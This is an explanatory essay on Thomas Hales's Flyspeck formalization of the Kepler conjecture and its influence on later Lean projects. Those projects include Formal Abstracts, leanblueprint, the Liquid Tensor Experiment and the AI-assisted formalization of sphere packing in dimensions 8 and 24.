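# Thomas Hales's influence on large-scale formalization after Flyspeck

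## What was Flyspeck, and what did it leave for others to use?

Thomas Hales is a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. In 1998 he and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to pack equal balls. From 2003 to 2014 he led Flyspeck, a project to write a proof of the conjecture in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Hales has since urged other mathematicians to do the same for the rest of mathematics. Many now do, mostly with different software, and AI systems increasingly write the proofs. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Hales, because other groups were checking large theorems by computer in the same years.

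A *formal proof* is a proof in a logical language where each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) remarks that a person could in theory check one by hand, but the number of steps makes it work for a computer. A *proof assistant* is a program that does this checking, and *formalization* is turning ordinary mathematics into definitions, statements and proofs that the program accepts. Flyspeck relied mainly on a proof assistant called HOL Light. According to the project's official account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017), HOL Light has three axioms and ten basic rules of inference. A kernel of a few hundred lines of code applies the rules, and only the kernel can produce a theorem, however long its proof. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore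 doesn't need to read the proof, but still has to read the statement to be sure that the team proved the right thing.

### The statement

Give every ball radius 1 and keep only the centres. A set V of points in space is then a packing if any two points of V less than 2 apart are the same point. Flyspeck's theorem is that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1,

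(number of points of V within distance r of the origin) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the count by r³ gives the density, apart from the balls that stick out at the edge. The bound then becomes π/√18 + c/r. The first term, about 0.7405, is the density of the face-centred cubic packing, the arrangement used in a pyramid of cannonballs. The second term approaches zero as the container grows.

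The bound is very weak for small containers. The theorem gives no value for c and lets it vary with the packing, but Hales's retrospective *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2022, posted in 2024) cites an informal calculation that c = 24373 works for all packings. With this c, the main term at r = 10 is about 740 and the error term about 2.4 million. Yet balls with centres within 10 of the origin all fit inside a ball of radius 11, so there can be at most 11³ = 1,331 of them. The theorem improves on this volume count only from about r = 94,000. It caps the density at 0.765 when r = 1,000,000 and at 0.7407 when r = 100,000,000. This weakness doesn't affect the conjecture, which concerns the limit, and 24373 is far from the best possible value. Scharf (2017) derived the value in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"* for a slightly different quantity, the share of the container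 that the balls fill in packings with no room for another ball. Her estimates give a smaller constant for the count of centres, so 24373 also works here.

The statement uses π, square roots, distances and the size of a finite set, none of which are in HOL Light's kernel, so someone has to define them and prove their basic properties. A *library* stores such definitions and theorems so that later proofs can cite a result instead of proving it again. Hales and his collaborators kept volume out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to inspect. They also formally proved that the remaining definitions behave as expected; for π, they bounded the distance between π/4 and the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …. Infinitely many other stackings of the same layers are as dense as the cannonball pyramid, so the statement does not include a claim that the pyramid is the only best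 packing.

### Why Hales began

The conjecture already had a bad reputation in 1998. Around 1990 the Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof, and Hales had published counterexamples to Hsiang's work in a heated dispute. The proof by Hales and Ferguson was then difficult for the *Annals of Mathematics* to review because so much of it was computer code. Hales recalls that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years, "until the referees became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. In a description of the review that Hales and colleagues quote, Jeffrey Lagarias wrote that detailed checks of many specific assertions had found them essentially correct, but that the nature of the proof made it hard for people to check every step reliably.

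Hales announced Flyspeck in January 2003, while the lengthy review of his proof was still under way. The name expands the initials FPK, for Formal Proof of Kepler. In the retrospective, he says that he was frustrated and wanted to bypass the referees, and that he also believed computer-assisted mathematics and formalization would become central to the subject. The timing supports the first motive. The evidence for the second is mainly his own account, written in 2022, when formalization had already spread. However, the project continued for eight years after the full proof was published, which frustration with the referees does not explain.

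### A 300-page text and three computations

The proof assumes that some packing has a density above 0.7405 and derives a contradiction. The conventional part, about 300 pages of text, divides space into cells fitted to the packing, using a partition that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. This reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its close neighbours. Each neighbour whose centre lies at distance t, between 2 and 2.52, has the weight (2.52 − t)/0.52, so a touching ball counts 1 and a ball at distance 2.52 counts 0. The rest of the proof must show that the weights never add up to more than 12, the total in the cannonball pyramid, where each ball touches twelve others. It is enough to consider arrangements of at most 15 neighbours.

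A computer search then lists the patterns that a counterexample could have. Each pattern is a plane graph, a network of points joined by lines that do not cross. Hales called a graph "tame" if it meets a long list of conditions that any counterexample must satisfy. The search goes through about two billion graphs to produce the final list of 18,762 tame graphs.

Linear programs, which are optimization problems with only linear constraints, rule these graphs out. Each graph comes with conditions on distances and angles, most of them nonlinear, and the method loosens them into linear ones. In a toy example, Hales and colleagues show that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 have no common solution. They replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. The constraints x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4 have no common solution, so the original pair has none either. For about half the graphs, the loosened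 constraints were too weak to rule the graph out, so the procedure split the problem into cases. In all there were 43,078 linear programs, which HOL Light can verify in about 15 hours.

The nonlinear inequalities took the most computation. The proof relies on nearly a thousand of them, in at most six variables, because six edge lengths fix the shape of a tetrahedron. The team proved them by interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges certain to contain the true value. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, subtracting the range of arctan x from the range of x places x − arctan x between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not rule out negative values. A finer method, which uses the derivative at the midpoint and a bound on the second derivative, gives 0.108 to 0.927 and so proves that the function is positive. Where the finer method fails, the program divides the region and tries again. HOL Light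 could not use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, because each small calculation had to be proved as a theorem. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the verification procedure, had to optimize it heavily. The inequalities, by then split into more than 23,000 pieces, still took about 5,000 processor-hours to verify on Microsoft's cloud.

Flyspeck's proof scripts, from which HOL Light constructs the formal proof, come to about half a million lines, and Hales estimates the labour at 20 work-years. The main groups were his own in Pittsburgh, Tobias Nipkow's in Munich, and one in Hanoi that Hoang Le Truong led and Mark Adams managed. Once the team had fixed the definitions and the statements of the lemmas, anyone could contribute from anywhere by proving a lemma. The team announced completion on 10 August 2014, and in 2017 its members thought that Flyspeck might hold the record for length. It has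 since been surpassed. In his 2026 post, Hales mentions an AI-written formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced by Anthropic that September, with 13 million lines produced in 11 days.

The computers checked a new proof, which Hales wrote for formalization in the book *Dense Sphere Packings*. Besides Marchal's cells, he used hypermaps, a combinatorial substitute for plane graphs that he adopted from Georges Gonthier's formalization of the four-colour theorem. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and a more significant one in the hardest estimate of the original text. Flyspeck therefore certifies the theorem, but not that the 1998 papers or their code were free of mistakes.

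### The part that stayed in Isabelle

In *Flyspeck I*, Bauer and Nipkow (2006) used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that the list of tame graphs is complete, and Nipkow later adapted the work to the revised proof. The main HOL Light theorem is therefore conditional: the Kepler conjecture holds if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list is complete. The team proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light sessions. They translated the Isabelle completeness statement into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there without reproving it.

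Hales calls this hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". If somebody had miscopied a definition, the HOL Light proof would assume something that had never been proved in Isabelle. The official account partly addresses this risk by noting that every tame graph has at most fifteen nodes and that everything else in the statement is bounded too. In principle, the whole claim could therefore be written as an enormous formula in true-or-false variables, which would mean the same in either system. This shows that a correctly copied statement can be safely transferred, but an auditor still has to compare the definitions to catch copying mistakes.

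Importing the Isabelle result directly into HOL Light was impractical. Isabelle had turned the enumeration into an ordinary program, run it, and accepted the result as a theorem, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow. Solovyev's later experiments suggested that HOL Light could do the classification in about 3,000 hours of computing. When Hales wrote his retrospective, bringing all the parts into one proof assistant was still unfinished.

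The Isabelle part of Flyspeck was only the graph classification, though some secondary pages get this wrong. *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, an entry in a collection of problems for the proof assistant Lean, lists the linear programming as the Isabelle part. The error may come from Steven Obua's early work on the linear programs, which did use Isabelle, but Solovyev completed that verification in HOL Light. Flyspeck's public repository has a separate directory for the Isabelle files, which concern the graphs.

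### What other projects could take

Hales says that much of the half million lines is suited only to the Kepler conjecture. Outside Harrison's libraries, the team proved most lemmas only as generally as the project needed. They avoided matrices and integration on curved surfaces such as the sphere, and they used a special case of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Anyone who needs the general theorem has to start from scratch. The project also ended up with three libraries for lists, a basic data structure. One came from Isabelle with the graphs, one came from the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) with a set of proof tools, and one was HOL Light's own. They differed in subtle ways, so a lemma from one could not be used in another until somebody had reconciled the definitions. Hales contrasts this with the Mathematical Components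 library, which organized the material behind another large formalization, the odd order theorem in group theory, and says Flyspeck would benefit from similar work.

The general-purpose libraries underneath Flyspeck have been reused more. John Harrison, the main author of HOL Light's libraries, contributed calculus in several variables, measure, integration, convex sets and polyhedra. According to the official account, the standard library grew "largely under the influence of Flyspeck", and it now includes widely useful results such as Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) describes an automatic translation of more than 20,000 theorems from HOL Light's Logic and Multivariate libraries into Rocq. Making them usable there first required about 8,000 lines of Rocq to prove that the two systems' real numbers, lists and other basic notions correspond.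 This is solid evidence of reuse, though the credit belongs largely to Harrison, with Flyspeck creating much of the demand for the library.

Solovyev's programs for checking linear programs and nonlinear inequalities work independently of the Kepler proof, and the project's scripts later served as data for machine learning. Hales also applied the bound of 12 on the neighbours' weights to two other open problems about packings, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture.

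Lean had inherited little of this directly. In June 2026, the entry for the Kepler conjecture on Lean's problem list still marked it as unsolved in Lean. According to the entry's notes, mathlib, Lean's shared library, included volume in three-dimensional space but had no definition of packing density, no Voronoi cells (the regions of points nearest to each centre) and no certified interval arithmetic like Flyspeck's.

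## How did Hales bring Kevin Buzzard and other mathematicians to Lean?

Flyspeck and the other large formal proofs of its time won over few mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of the best-known advocates of Lean, discussed this in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2022. He listed formal proofs of the prime number theorem and the four-colour theorem from 2004, Hales's proof of the Jordan curve theorem from 2005, and the odd order theorem from 2013, and said that mathematicians had hardly reacted. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, recalls much the same in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), but names two notable exceptions, the set theorists Dana Scott and Ken Kunen.

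Buzzard (2019) explained his colleagues' indifference to formal proofs in *The future of mathematics?*, slides for a talk at Microsoft Research. They liked high-level arguments about modern objects and relied on senior experts to decide which proofs were right. They had accepted the odd order theorem long before anyone formalized it, and John Thompson had received a Fields Medal in 1970 partly for proving it. Another formal proof of an old theorem was unlikely to change their minds.

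### The lecture of 10 July 2017

The best evidence of Hales's influence is a timeline in the same slides of how Buzzard came to Lean. Buzzard was already nervous about errors in the mathematical literature and was teaching Imperial's introductory course on proof. In June 2017 he saw an online question about the Coq proof of the odd order theorem and spent two weeks trying Coq. Then he saw Hales speak at Big Proof, a summer programme at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, and realised that it might be possible, in theory, to formalize all of mathematics. "I chose Lean, because of Hales," Buzzard wrote. He stayed with it because he believed no other system was ready for that goal.

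Hales gave at least three lectures at Big Proof that July: *Big Conjectures* on the 10th, *New Challenges with Large Proofs* on the 19th and *An overview of the Flyspeck project* on the 26th. The link in Buzzard's slides contains the date and time of the first, 10 a.m. on 10 July. In the abstract for that lecture, Hales (2017) asked whether formalization could help people understand the statements of complicated conjectures, such as the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Buzzard's 2022 summary is more specific. He remembered Hales concluding that it was now feasible to build a system able to understand the statement of every new theorem in the serious pure mathematics journals.

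Buzzard watched the lecture online. "If you hadn't streamed it, I never would have seen it," he said on the Isaac Newton Institute's podcast seven years later, according to the notes for the episode *Exploring 'Mathlib' and the digitisation of mathematics*. He also said that Big Proof had changed his life completely. Buzzard had already found Coq, but Hales gave him a reason to switch to Lean and a much larger goal.

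That autumn Buzzard started the Xena Project, a club where Imperial undergraduates learned Lean. Of the first students, only Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau stayed, and both became experts. By 2019 his students had formalized many results, including quadratic reciprocity, Sylow's theorems and the fundamental theorem of algebra.

### Stating theorems without proving them

Hales called his proposal Formal Abstracts. According to the project's website, he began it in 2017, and an entry formalizes the main results of a paper without their proofs. The idea is older, since his July 2018 talk, *Formal Abstracts*, reused a slide dated 6 January 2016 that set three requirements for the service. It would state the main theorems of every published paper in a language that both people and machines could read, link each term to a precise definition, and ground all of this in one logical foundation.

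Hales argued that formalizing every proof was unreasonable with the technology of the time, but that formalizing the statements seemed possible. Formalizing only the statement can save much of the work. In Flyspeck, the theorem takes one line and the proof scripts take half a million lines. It saves less when the statement itself uses advanced concepts.

In *What makes a mathematician tick?*, Buzzard (2019) presented the plan to a theorem-proving conference as "an idea, coming from Tom Hales". His example was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Part of the conjecture is that an equation y² = x³ + Ax + B, with A and B rational, has infinitely many rational solutions exactly when a certain function L(s) is zero at s = 1. L(s) is defined by an infinite sum, but the general theorem on its convergence applies only when the real part of s is above 3/2. The only known way to extend the function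 to s = 1 uses the theorem behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that proof takes thousands of pages. Buzzard concluded that a formalizer would more or less have to prove Fermat's Last Theorem just to make sense of L(1).

An easier way to write the statement is to refer to any function that is analytic on the whole complex plane and agrees with the sum wherever the sum converges. At most one such function exists, so the conjecture keeps its meaning and can be stated before anyone proves that the function exists. Somebody still has to define elliptic curves, Galois cohomology and the other terms. Buzzard estimated that a postdoc working with him could do this in Lean within a couple of years, and that the definitions would be enough to state 20 conjectures and 20 deep theorems.

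### Who made Lean, and what Hales thought of it

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, he wanted to prove that programs do exactly what they should, instead of testing them and fixing what breaks. He was not trying to win over mathematicians. The article is based on an interview with Kevin Hartnett about *The Proof in the Code*, his 2026 history of Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post about the book, gives the same motive, but it wrongly lists Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture among the big Lean projects.

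Some logicians were involved with Lean before Hales. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University and his student Floris van Doorn were among de Moura's co-authors on *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)*, which already described two libraries of formal mathematics. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib in the summer of 2017, when de Moura separated the mathematical library from the program so that his team could concentrate on the latter. Carneiro had formalized the prime number theorem in Metamath, a much more basic system, and Hölzl had worked in Isabelle. Hundreds of volunteers have since built mathlib. Hartnett describes four or five mathematicians who risked established careers for Lean because it offered a different way of being certain. In the acknowledgements of *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard thanked the Lean community for welcoming him, de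 Moura for writing "my favourite computer game" and Carneiro for teaching him to play it.

Hales probably chose Lean for both technical and local reasons. In his 2018 talk he explained dependent types, which Lean has and HOL Light lacks. They let a type vary with a value, as the space ℝⁿ varies with the number n. The local reason is that Carnegie Mellon, like Hales's university, is in Pittsburgh. In *Formal Abstracts*, van Doorn (2018) named Avigad, Carneiro, Hölzl and Rob Lewis, all Lean users, as people involved in the project. Paulson disputes that modern mathematics needs dependent types. In 2021 he and two colleagues defined schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, in Isabelle, which lacks dependent types.

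Hales knew that Lean had faults. In the 2018 talk he joked that it would be massive despite its name, and that "keep out" signs hung on the fence around the building site. That September he published a review listing its faults. He thought the kernel was bloated and the system very hard to learn, and he complained that Lean 3 had broken the libraries written for Lean 2. Several of his other complaints concerned algebra. A user who wanted a ring with a compatible topology had to declare the ring, the topology and their compatibility separately, and the library held one copy of its basic algebra for addition and another for multiplication. Buzzard (2018), in *Hales' review of Lean*, asked other users to respond to the review, and contributors to the nForum, a discussion site for category theorists, argued over the same list.

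Lean users accepted some of Hales's criticisms. Carneiro answered that the old libraries had been "morally" replaced, and Simon Hudon said that Lean's kernel omitted several features found in Coq's. Reid Barton wondered how many of the faults were specific to Lean and how many were common to all formal systems. Hales was right to worry about compatibility. Chow wrote in *Questions on proof assistants* (May 2020) that he had not taken up Lean mainly because it was unstable, since the coming Lean 4 would break the libraries again. Hales still kept Lean for Formal Abstracts.

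### Can anyone trust a definition before proving theorems about it?

The main objection to Formal Abstracts is that a proof assistant cannot check whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean. If a definition accidentally excludes every object, any claim about all such objects becomes true, and the program accepts it. People usually discover such mistakes when they try to prove something and the proof fails or is suspiciously easy. Van Doorn raised this problem on a slide about his own group's project, noting that one definition in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had needed nearly 40 revisions. He also pointed out that some definitions name an object whose existence is a theorem. His answer was to "Do Formal Abstracts anyway", though Hales might have replied differently.

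The argument resumed when Bordg (2020) asked in *formal abstracts*, on the Lean users' forum, whether mathlib would accept such entries. Rob Lewis asked how anyone could tell that a definition was right without proving anything about it. Buzzard called this "CS paranoia". He thought mathematicians would usually get the definition right, and whoever later proved the lemmas could fix any mistakes. He thought the rule did more harm by keeping people away, because newcomers who could prove theorems about rings often could not write the definitions in a form Lean would accept. One student had almost given up over discrete valuation rings, for which Wikipedia gives about ten equivalent definitions.

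Lewis's argument was stronger when applied to a shared library, where other people's work depends on each definition. After a long private exchange, Buzzard agreed to keep definitions without theorems in a separate repository. Eight months later he wrote that mathlib's definition of a scheme had taken several years of thought and several wrong turns, most of them his own. But Buzzard's approach suits a catalogue of statements better, since an error in one entry need not affect the others.

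### Perfectoid spaces

As evidence that one could start from the top, Buzzard cited the definition of a perfectoid space in Lean, which he had finished in May 2019 with Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot. Peter Scholze, who introduced these spaces in arithmetic geometry, received a Fields Medal in 2018 partly for his work on them. Buzzard, Commelin and Massot wrote the outline first, using Lean's placeholder "sorry" for missing definitions and proofs, and then built the foundations needed to replace the placeholders.

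Defining perfectoid spaces in Lean took a lot of work. Buzzard explained why by comparing them to surfaces, which are spaces covered by pieces that look like a disc. Defining a surface formally requires first proving that a disc is a space, which is easy. The local pieces of a perfectoid space are far more complicated, and constructing them and checking their properties took about 10,000 lines. Buzzard says in aboutlogic's *Kevin Buzzard*, a podcast interview, that when the team finished, the only example they could construct was the empty set. The project therefore showed that Lean could express a difficult modern definition, but it barely tested whether the definition was right.

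The general idea of formalizing modern definitions reached Buzzard from Hales, but the evidence suggests that Buzzard chose perfectoid spaces as the example himself. Hales had mentioned them in slides from March 2017, four months before the Cambridge lecture, where a long list of concepts needed to state results in one branch of number theory ended with "rigid geometry, perfectoid spaces, ...". When Buzzard came across those slides in May 2020, he did not remember having seen the list (Buzzard 2020, *Hales 2017 Obergurgl*). He chose perfectoid spaces because he wanted to test Lean on a complex definition and to learn the definition properly, and he openly called the project a publicity stunt. In July 2018, Hales credited Buzzard with leading the discussion about putting Scholze's work into Lean.

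The stunt worked, and Buzzard received invitations from mathematics departments across Europe. He recalls that Scholze saw both how little the team had proved and how much undergraduate mathematics Lean now contained. In December 2020 Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to check one of his theorems. Hales influenced this challenge at most indirectly, through Buzzard.

### What became of Formal Abstracts

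In 2018 Hales won a Sloan Foundation grant for the project. The plan was for a small team to build a library of definitions. Mathematicians would then submit entries through a website, a technical team in Hanoi would polish them, and editors and referees would review them. Van Doorn, who had not yet worked on the project, called it "vaporware" that August.

By June 2019 he had joined the University of Pittsburgh and was working with Hales, Jesse Han and Kody Vajjha on *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. The theorem suits the method well because its proof fills many thousands of journal pages but its statement is a list of groups, though some are hard to define.

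The Pittsburgh group's best-known result in Lean was a complete formal proof that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis says that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen first proved this independence. Han, who later worked on AI provers, and van Doorn formalized it in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2020). They used models in which a statement can take many values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Every axiom has the value 1, and so does anything that can be proved from the axioms. The hypothesis has the value 0 in one model, so the axioms cannot prove it, and the value 1 in another, so they cannot refute it. Hales was not an author, and van Doorn already had years of experience with Lean, so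 Hales's contribution was mainly to bring people together in Pittsburgh.

The public service never opened. In February 2021, Huỳnh (2021) wrote in *is formal abstracts maintained* that the project looked inactive, and Buzzard replied that Hales had been thinking about controlled natural language, a restricted form of English that a computer can interpret. The project's website still says that the project is in a design phase and that no contributions are wanted.

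Buzzard has since taken up the goal, alongside his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He hired postdocs with money from the foundation Renaissance Philanthropy to state recent theorems from leading journals in Lean. *The Annals Challenge*, a 2026 post on his Xena blog, announced the first 50, which cover about a fifth of the papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020. The project is close to the first requirement on Hales's slide of January 2016, and Buzzard credited Hales with the idea in 2019 and 2022. He thinks covering most of the remaining papers will be a formidable task, because many of their theorems use objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

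## Do later large projects work the way Flyspeck did?

A proof on Flyspeck's scale needs a plan that many people can follow at once. Hales's plan was his 2012 book, *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*. Lean users now call such a plan a *blueprint*. It is a detailed proof for human readers, divided into small linked lemmas, from which people or AI systems write the formal proof.

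### The book behind Flyspeck

In his retrospective, Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it, and he counts himself a revisionist. Every week he asked whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing text would help the project more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revision would. One reason was that his proof was new and had not had the usual review, while other teams were formalizing polished second-generation proofs.

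At first, spelling out the original way of dividing space lengthened the revised text to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. Marchal's partition shortened it again but required more cases and longer computations. While preparing the blueprint, before HOL Light had checked most of the proof, Hales and several collaborators also found that an argument in the published version was incomplete. They reported this in 2009.

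Each lemma in the book has a random seven-letter code, which also appears in the HOL Light scripts. A lemma's number changes when the author moves a section, but its code does not. Lemma 2.25, for example, has the code OUIJTWY. For y between −1 and 1, it states that

arccos(y) + arctan₂(√(1 − y²), y) = π/2.

Here arctan₂(a, b) is the angle from the horizontal axis to the point (a, b), and the point (√(1 − y²), y) lies on the unit circle at height y. When y = 1/2, the arccosine is 60° and the point's angle is 30°. These are the two acute angles of a right triangle, so they sum to 90°. The formal statement also covers y = −1/2, where the angles are 120° and −30°, and y = 1, where computing the second angle as an ordinary arctangent would require dividing by zero.

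The order of the two arguments matters. Many programming languages put the vertical coordinate first, and with that convention the sum for y = 1/2 would be 120°. Hales therefore labelled the definitions as well. In the book's source file, the definition of arccos is labelled with the code QZTBJMH and the name of the matching HOL Light function, acs. One line in the scripts makes the lemma's code, OUIJTWY, a second name for the theorem acs_atn2.

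The codes only link the book to the formal script. When a lemma in the book changed, somebody also had to change the script, which Hales says took considerable effort. For a second formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, he would want software to generate the formal text from the informal one.

### Massot's software

Patrick Massot, one of the three who defined perfectoid spaces in Lean, built the tool leanblueprint in 2020. According to its documentation, PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, he made it for a project on sphere eversion. Stephen Smale proved in 1958 that a sphere can turn inside out smoothly, without creasing, if its surface may pass through itself. Massot, van Doorn and Nash (2022) explain in *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion* that Massot wrote the blueprint before the formalization started, partly so that people who didn't know the subject could help.

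A leanblueprint source file is LaTeX, which most mathematicians write in, with a few extra commands. These name the matching Lean declaration, mark a statement or proof as formalized, and list the earlier results that the statement or proof needs. Authors list these dependencies separately for the statement and the proof. In the documentation's example, stating Smale's theorem requires only the definition of an immersion (a smooth map without creases), but proving it requires two more results. Contributors can therefore state a theorem long before anyone can prove it.

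The software uses these lists to draw a graph of the whole project. Blue marks what is ready to state or prove, green what is finished, and orange what needs more work on paper first. A web version of the blueprint links each result to its Lean code, and another command checks that every Lean name in the blueprint exists. The blueprint serves the same purpose as Hales's codes and also shows contributors what to do next. However, neither the graph nor the name check shows whether the English and Lean versions of a lemma mean the same thing, so people still have to compare them.

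The appendix to *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) describes the blueprint for a formalization that ran from January to July 2022. The blueprint contained expanded versions of every statement and proof, including "obvious" steps that the paper had left out, with some proofs in a new order. Writing it required no knowledge of Lean. *Coordinating large formalization projects* (Massot, 2025) lists 36 projects that had used the blueprint software by September 2025.

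### Did the method come from Hales?

Massot and his co-authors call writing a blueprint first "a well-known strategy" and cite Hales for a much larger example. They present only the software as new. In *reference for leanblueprint*, Uskuplu (2025) asked for a paper about the tool, and Massot replied that none existed apart from this short section of their paper. Massot's 2025 slides also give the full title of Hales's book in a history of large projects, just before they describe Massot's own path from perfectoid spaces to leanblueprint.

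Massot thus acknowledges Hales's book as a precedent, but he doesn't say in either place that he took the name or the method from it. Van Doorn had worked with Hales in Pittsburgh and could have passed the idea on, but that is a guess. Hales used the word in this sense at least eight years before the software existed.

The method also has other sources. Lumsdaine's *Blueprints for formalisation in Coq* traces it to software engineering, citing a 1978 work, and to Georges Gonthier's formalization of the odd order theorem. It doesn't mention Hales, although Lumsdaine was adapting leanblueprint for Coq. Hales also borrowed from Gonthier. Besides the hypermaps, Flyspeck used a HOL Light version of the proof tools Gonthier had developed for the four-colour theorem.

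According to Massot's slides, Gonthier's odd order project had a small core team that worked by email and in meetings, on a result that experts understood very well. Flyspeck had to rework its proof heavily, and it offered cash bounties on 700 lemmas, which about ten people collected. Flyspeck is therefore the closer precedent for handing out small tasks to outsiders, but Gonthier's project is at least as good a precedent for planning dependencies carefully.

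The size of the proofs also explains part of the resemblance. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean (2026)* reports that the team briefly tried to work straight from the research paper, then realised it needed a detailed blueprint, which came to 179 lemmas.

### Large projects before AI took over the proving

In December 2020, Peter Scholze posed the challenge that led to the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Like Hales, he wanted a computer to check a recent proof of his own that was hard to referee. The theorem, which concerns spaces of measures, lets mathematicians treat much of real analysis with the methods of algebra. Scholze wrote that while looking for the proof he had been unable to keep all the objects in his "RAM".

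In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) describe leading the project, which they completed with about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists on 14 July 2022. They picked a target, wrote down the properties it had to have, broke it into simpler parts and treated each part as a new target. Contributors could use an object by relying on its listed properties, without knowing how it had been constructed. Hales likewise describes Flyspeck's definitions and lemma statements as a specification for the project. But Commelin and Topaz say their approach arose naturally during the work, and they compare it to software engineering, so the similarity doesn't establish that Flyspeck influenced them.

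Terence Tao's project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture was much faster than Flyspeck. The theorem is that if a set of binary strings grows little when its members are added together, a few shifted copies of a subgroup cover it. Tao published a tour of the blueprint on 18 November 2023. On 5 December, he announced in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (Tao, 2023) that Lean had accepted the proof. He thanked 19 people by name, above all Yaël Dillies, who had got the project running in 48 hours. Flyspeck took 11 years, but its proof was far longer and depended on huge computations, and Tao's group could build on mathlib.

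These projects also contribute more to a shared library than Flyspeck, whose lemmas were mostly narrow. Massot and his co-authors expected about two-thirds of their sphere eversion code to end up in mathlib, and the Carleson team separated reusable material from material specific to its theorem.

### Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24

In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions places their centres on the E₈ lattice, a highly symmetric grid of points. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Her proof uses a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, which needs just one smooth, rapidly decaying function f that is not zero everywhere. This f must never be positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves, must never be negative. No packing can then have a density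 above

f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2).

Viazovska constructed a function for which this bound is exactly π⁴/384. Formalizing her proof therefore required little of the heavy computation that Flyspeck needed, but a lot of theory, especially about modular forms, the highly symmetric functions she used.

Buzzard helped start the Lean project. The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project recall that after a lecture in Lausanne in November 2023, he introduced Viazovska to Sidharth Hariharan, an Imperial undergraduate he had taught about Lean. According to *Sphere Packing in Lean*, by Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues, Viazovska wrote the first blueprint at Buzzard's suggestion. She and Hariharan launched the project in March 2024. Gareth Ma worked on the basic definitions, Chris Birkbeck and Seewoo Lee worked on modular forms, and Bhavik Mehta supervised Hariharan's work on Viazovska's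 function. In Hales's terms, the team were revisionists because they replaced Viazovska's proof of the final inequalities with a more algebraic one by Lee.

The Lean theorem is also stated differently: Flyspeck counted centres, while the Lean statement defines density through volume and then takes the least upper bound of that density over all packings. A reader has more definitions to check, but the definition of volume comes from mathlib, which many other projects use.

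The company Math, Inc. began contributing in November 2025 with its AI system Gauss, then went quiet, and the maintainers thought it had lost interest. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, who had earlier worked with Hales in Pittsburgh, told Hariharan that Gauss had finished dimension 8. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss worked from their blueprint and Lean code and took five days. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a further pass cut it to 60,000. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the team had expected the rest to take six more months. The maintainers reviewed the code before the joint announcement in February.

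Gauss took another two weeks to formalize the dimension 24 proof. It had no blueprint and started from the original research paper, although the dimension 8 work had supplied many of the definitions. The code for both dimensions peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss reduced it to about 200,000 before release. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives over 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, but Math, Inc. describes its figure of about 200,000 as the total for both dimensions.

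Much of the clean-up remained. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated passages, and separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Shortening the code from 80,000 to 60,000 lines was harder than generating it. They were also still investigating how closely Gauss had followed the intended proof. The remaining work matters because "the correctness of Viazovska's result was never in doubt", as Jeremy Avigad put it in a remark they quote. The participants had wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries for later work, and a finished proof only partly meets those aims.

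Hariharan et al. and Math, Inc. both mention Hales in their histories of the problem as the person who settled dimension 3 and then formally verified his proof. Neither credits him with the way the project was organized.

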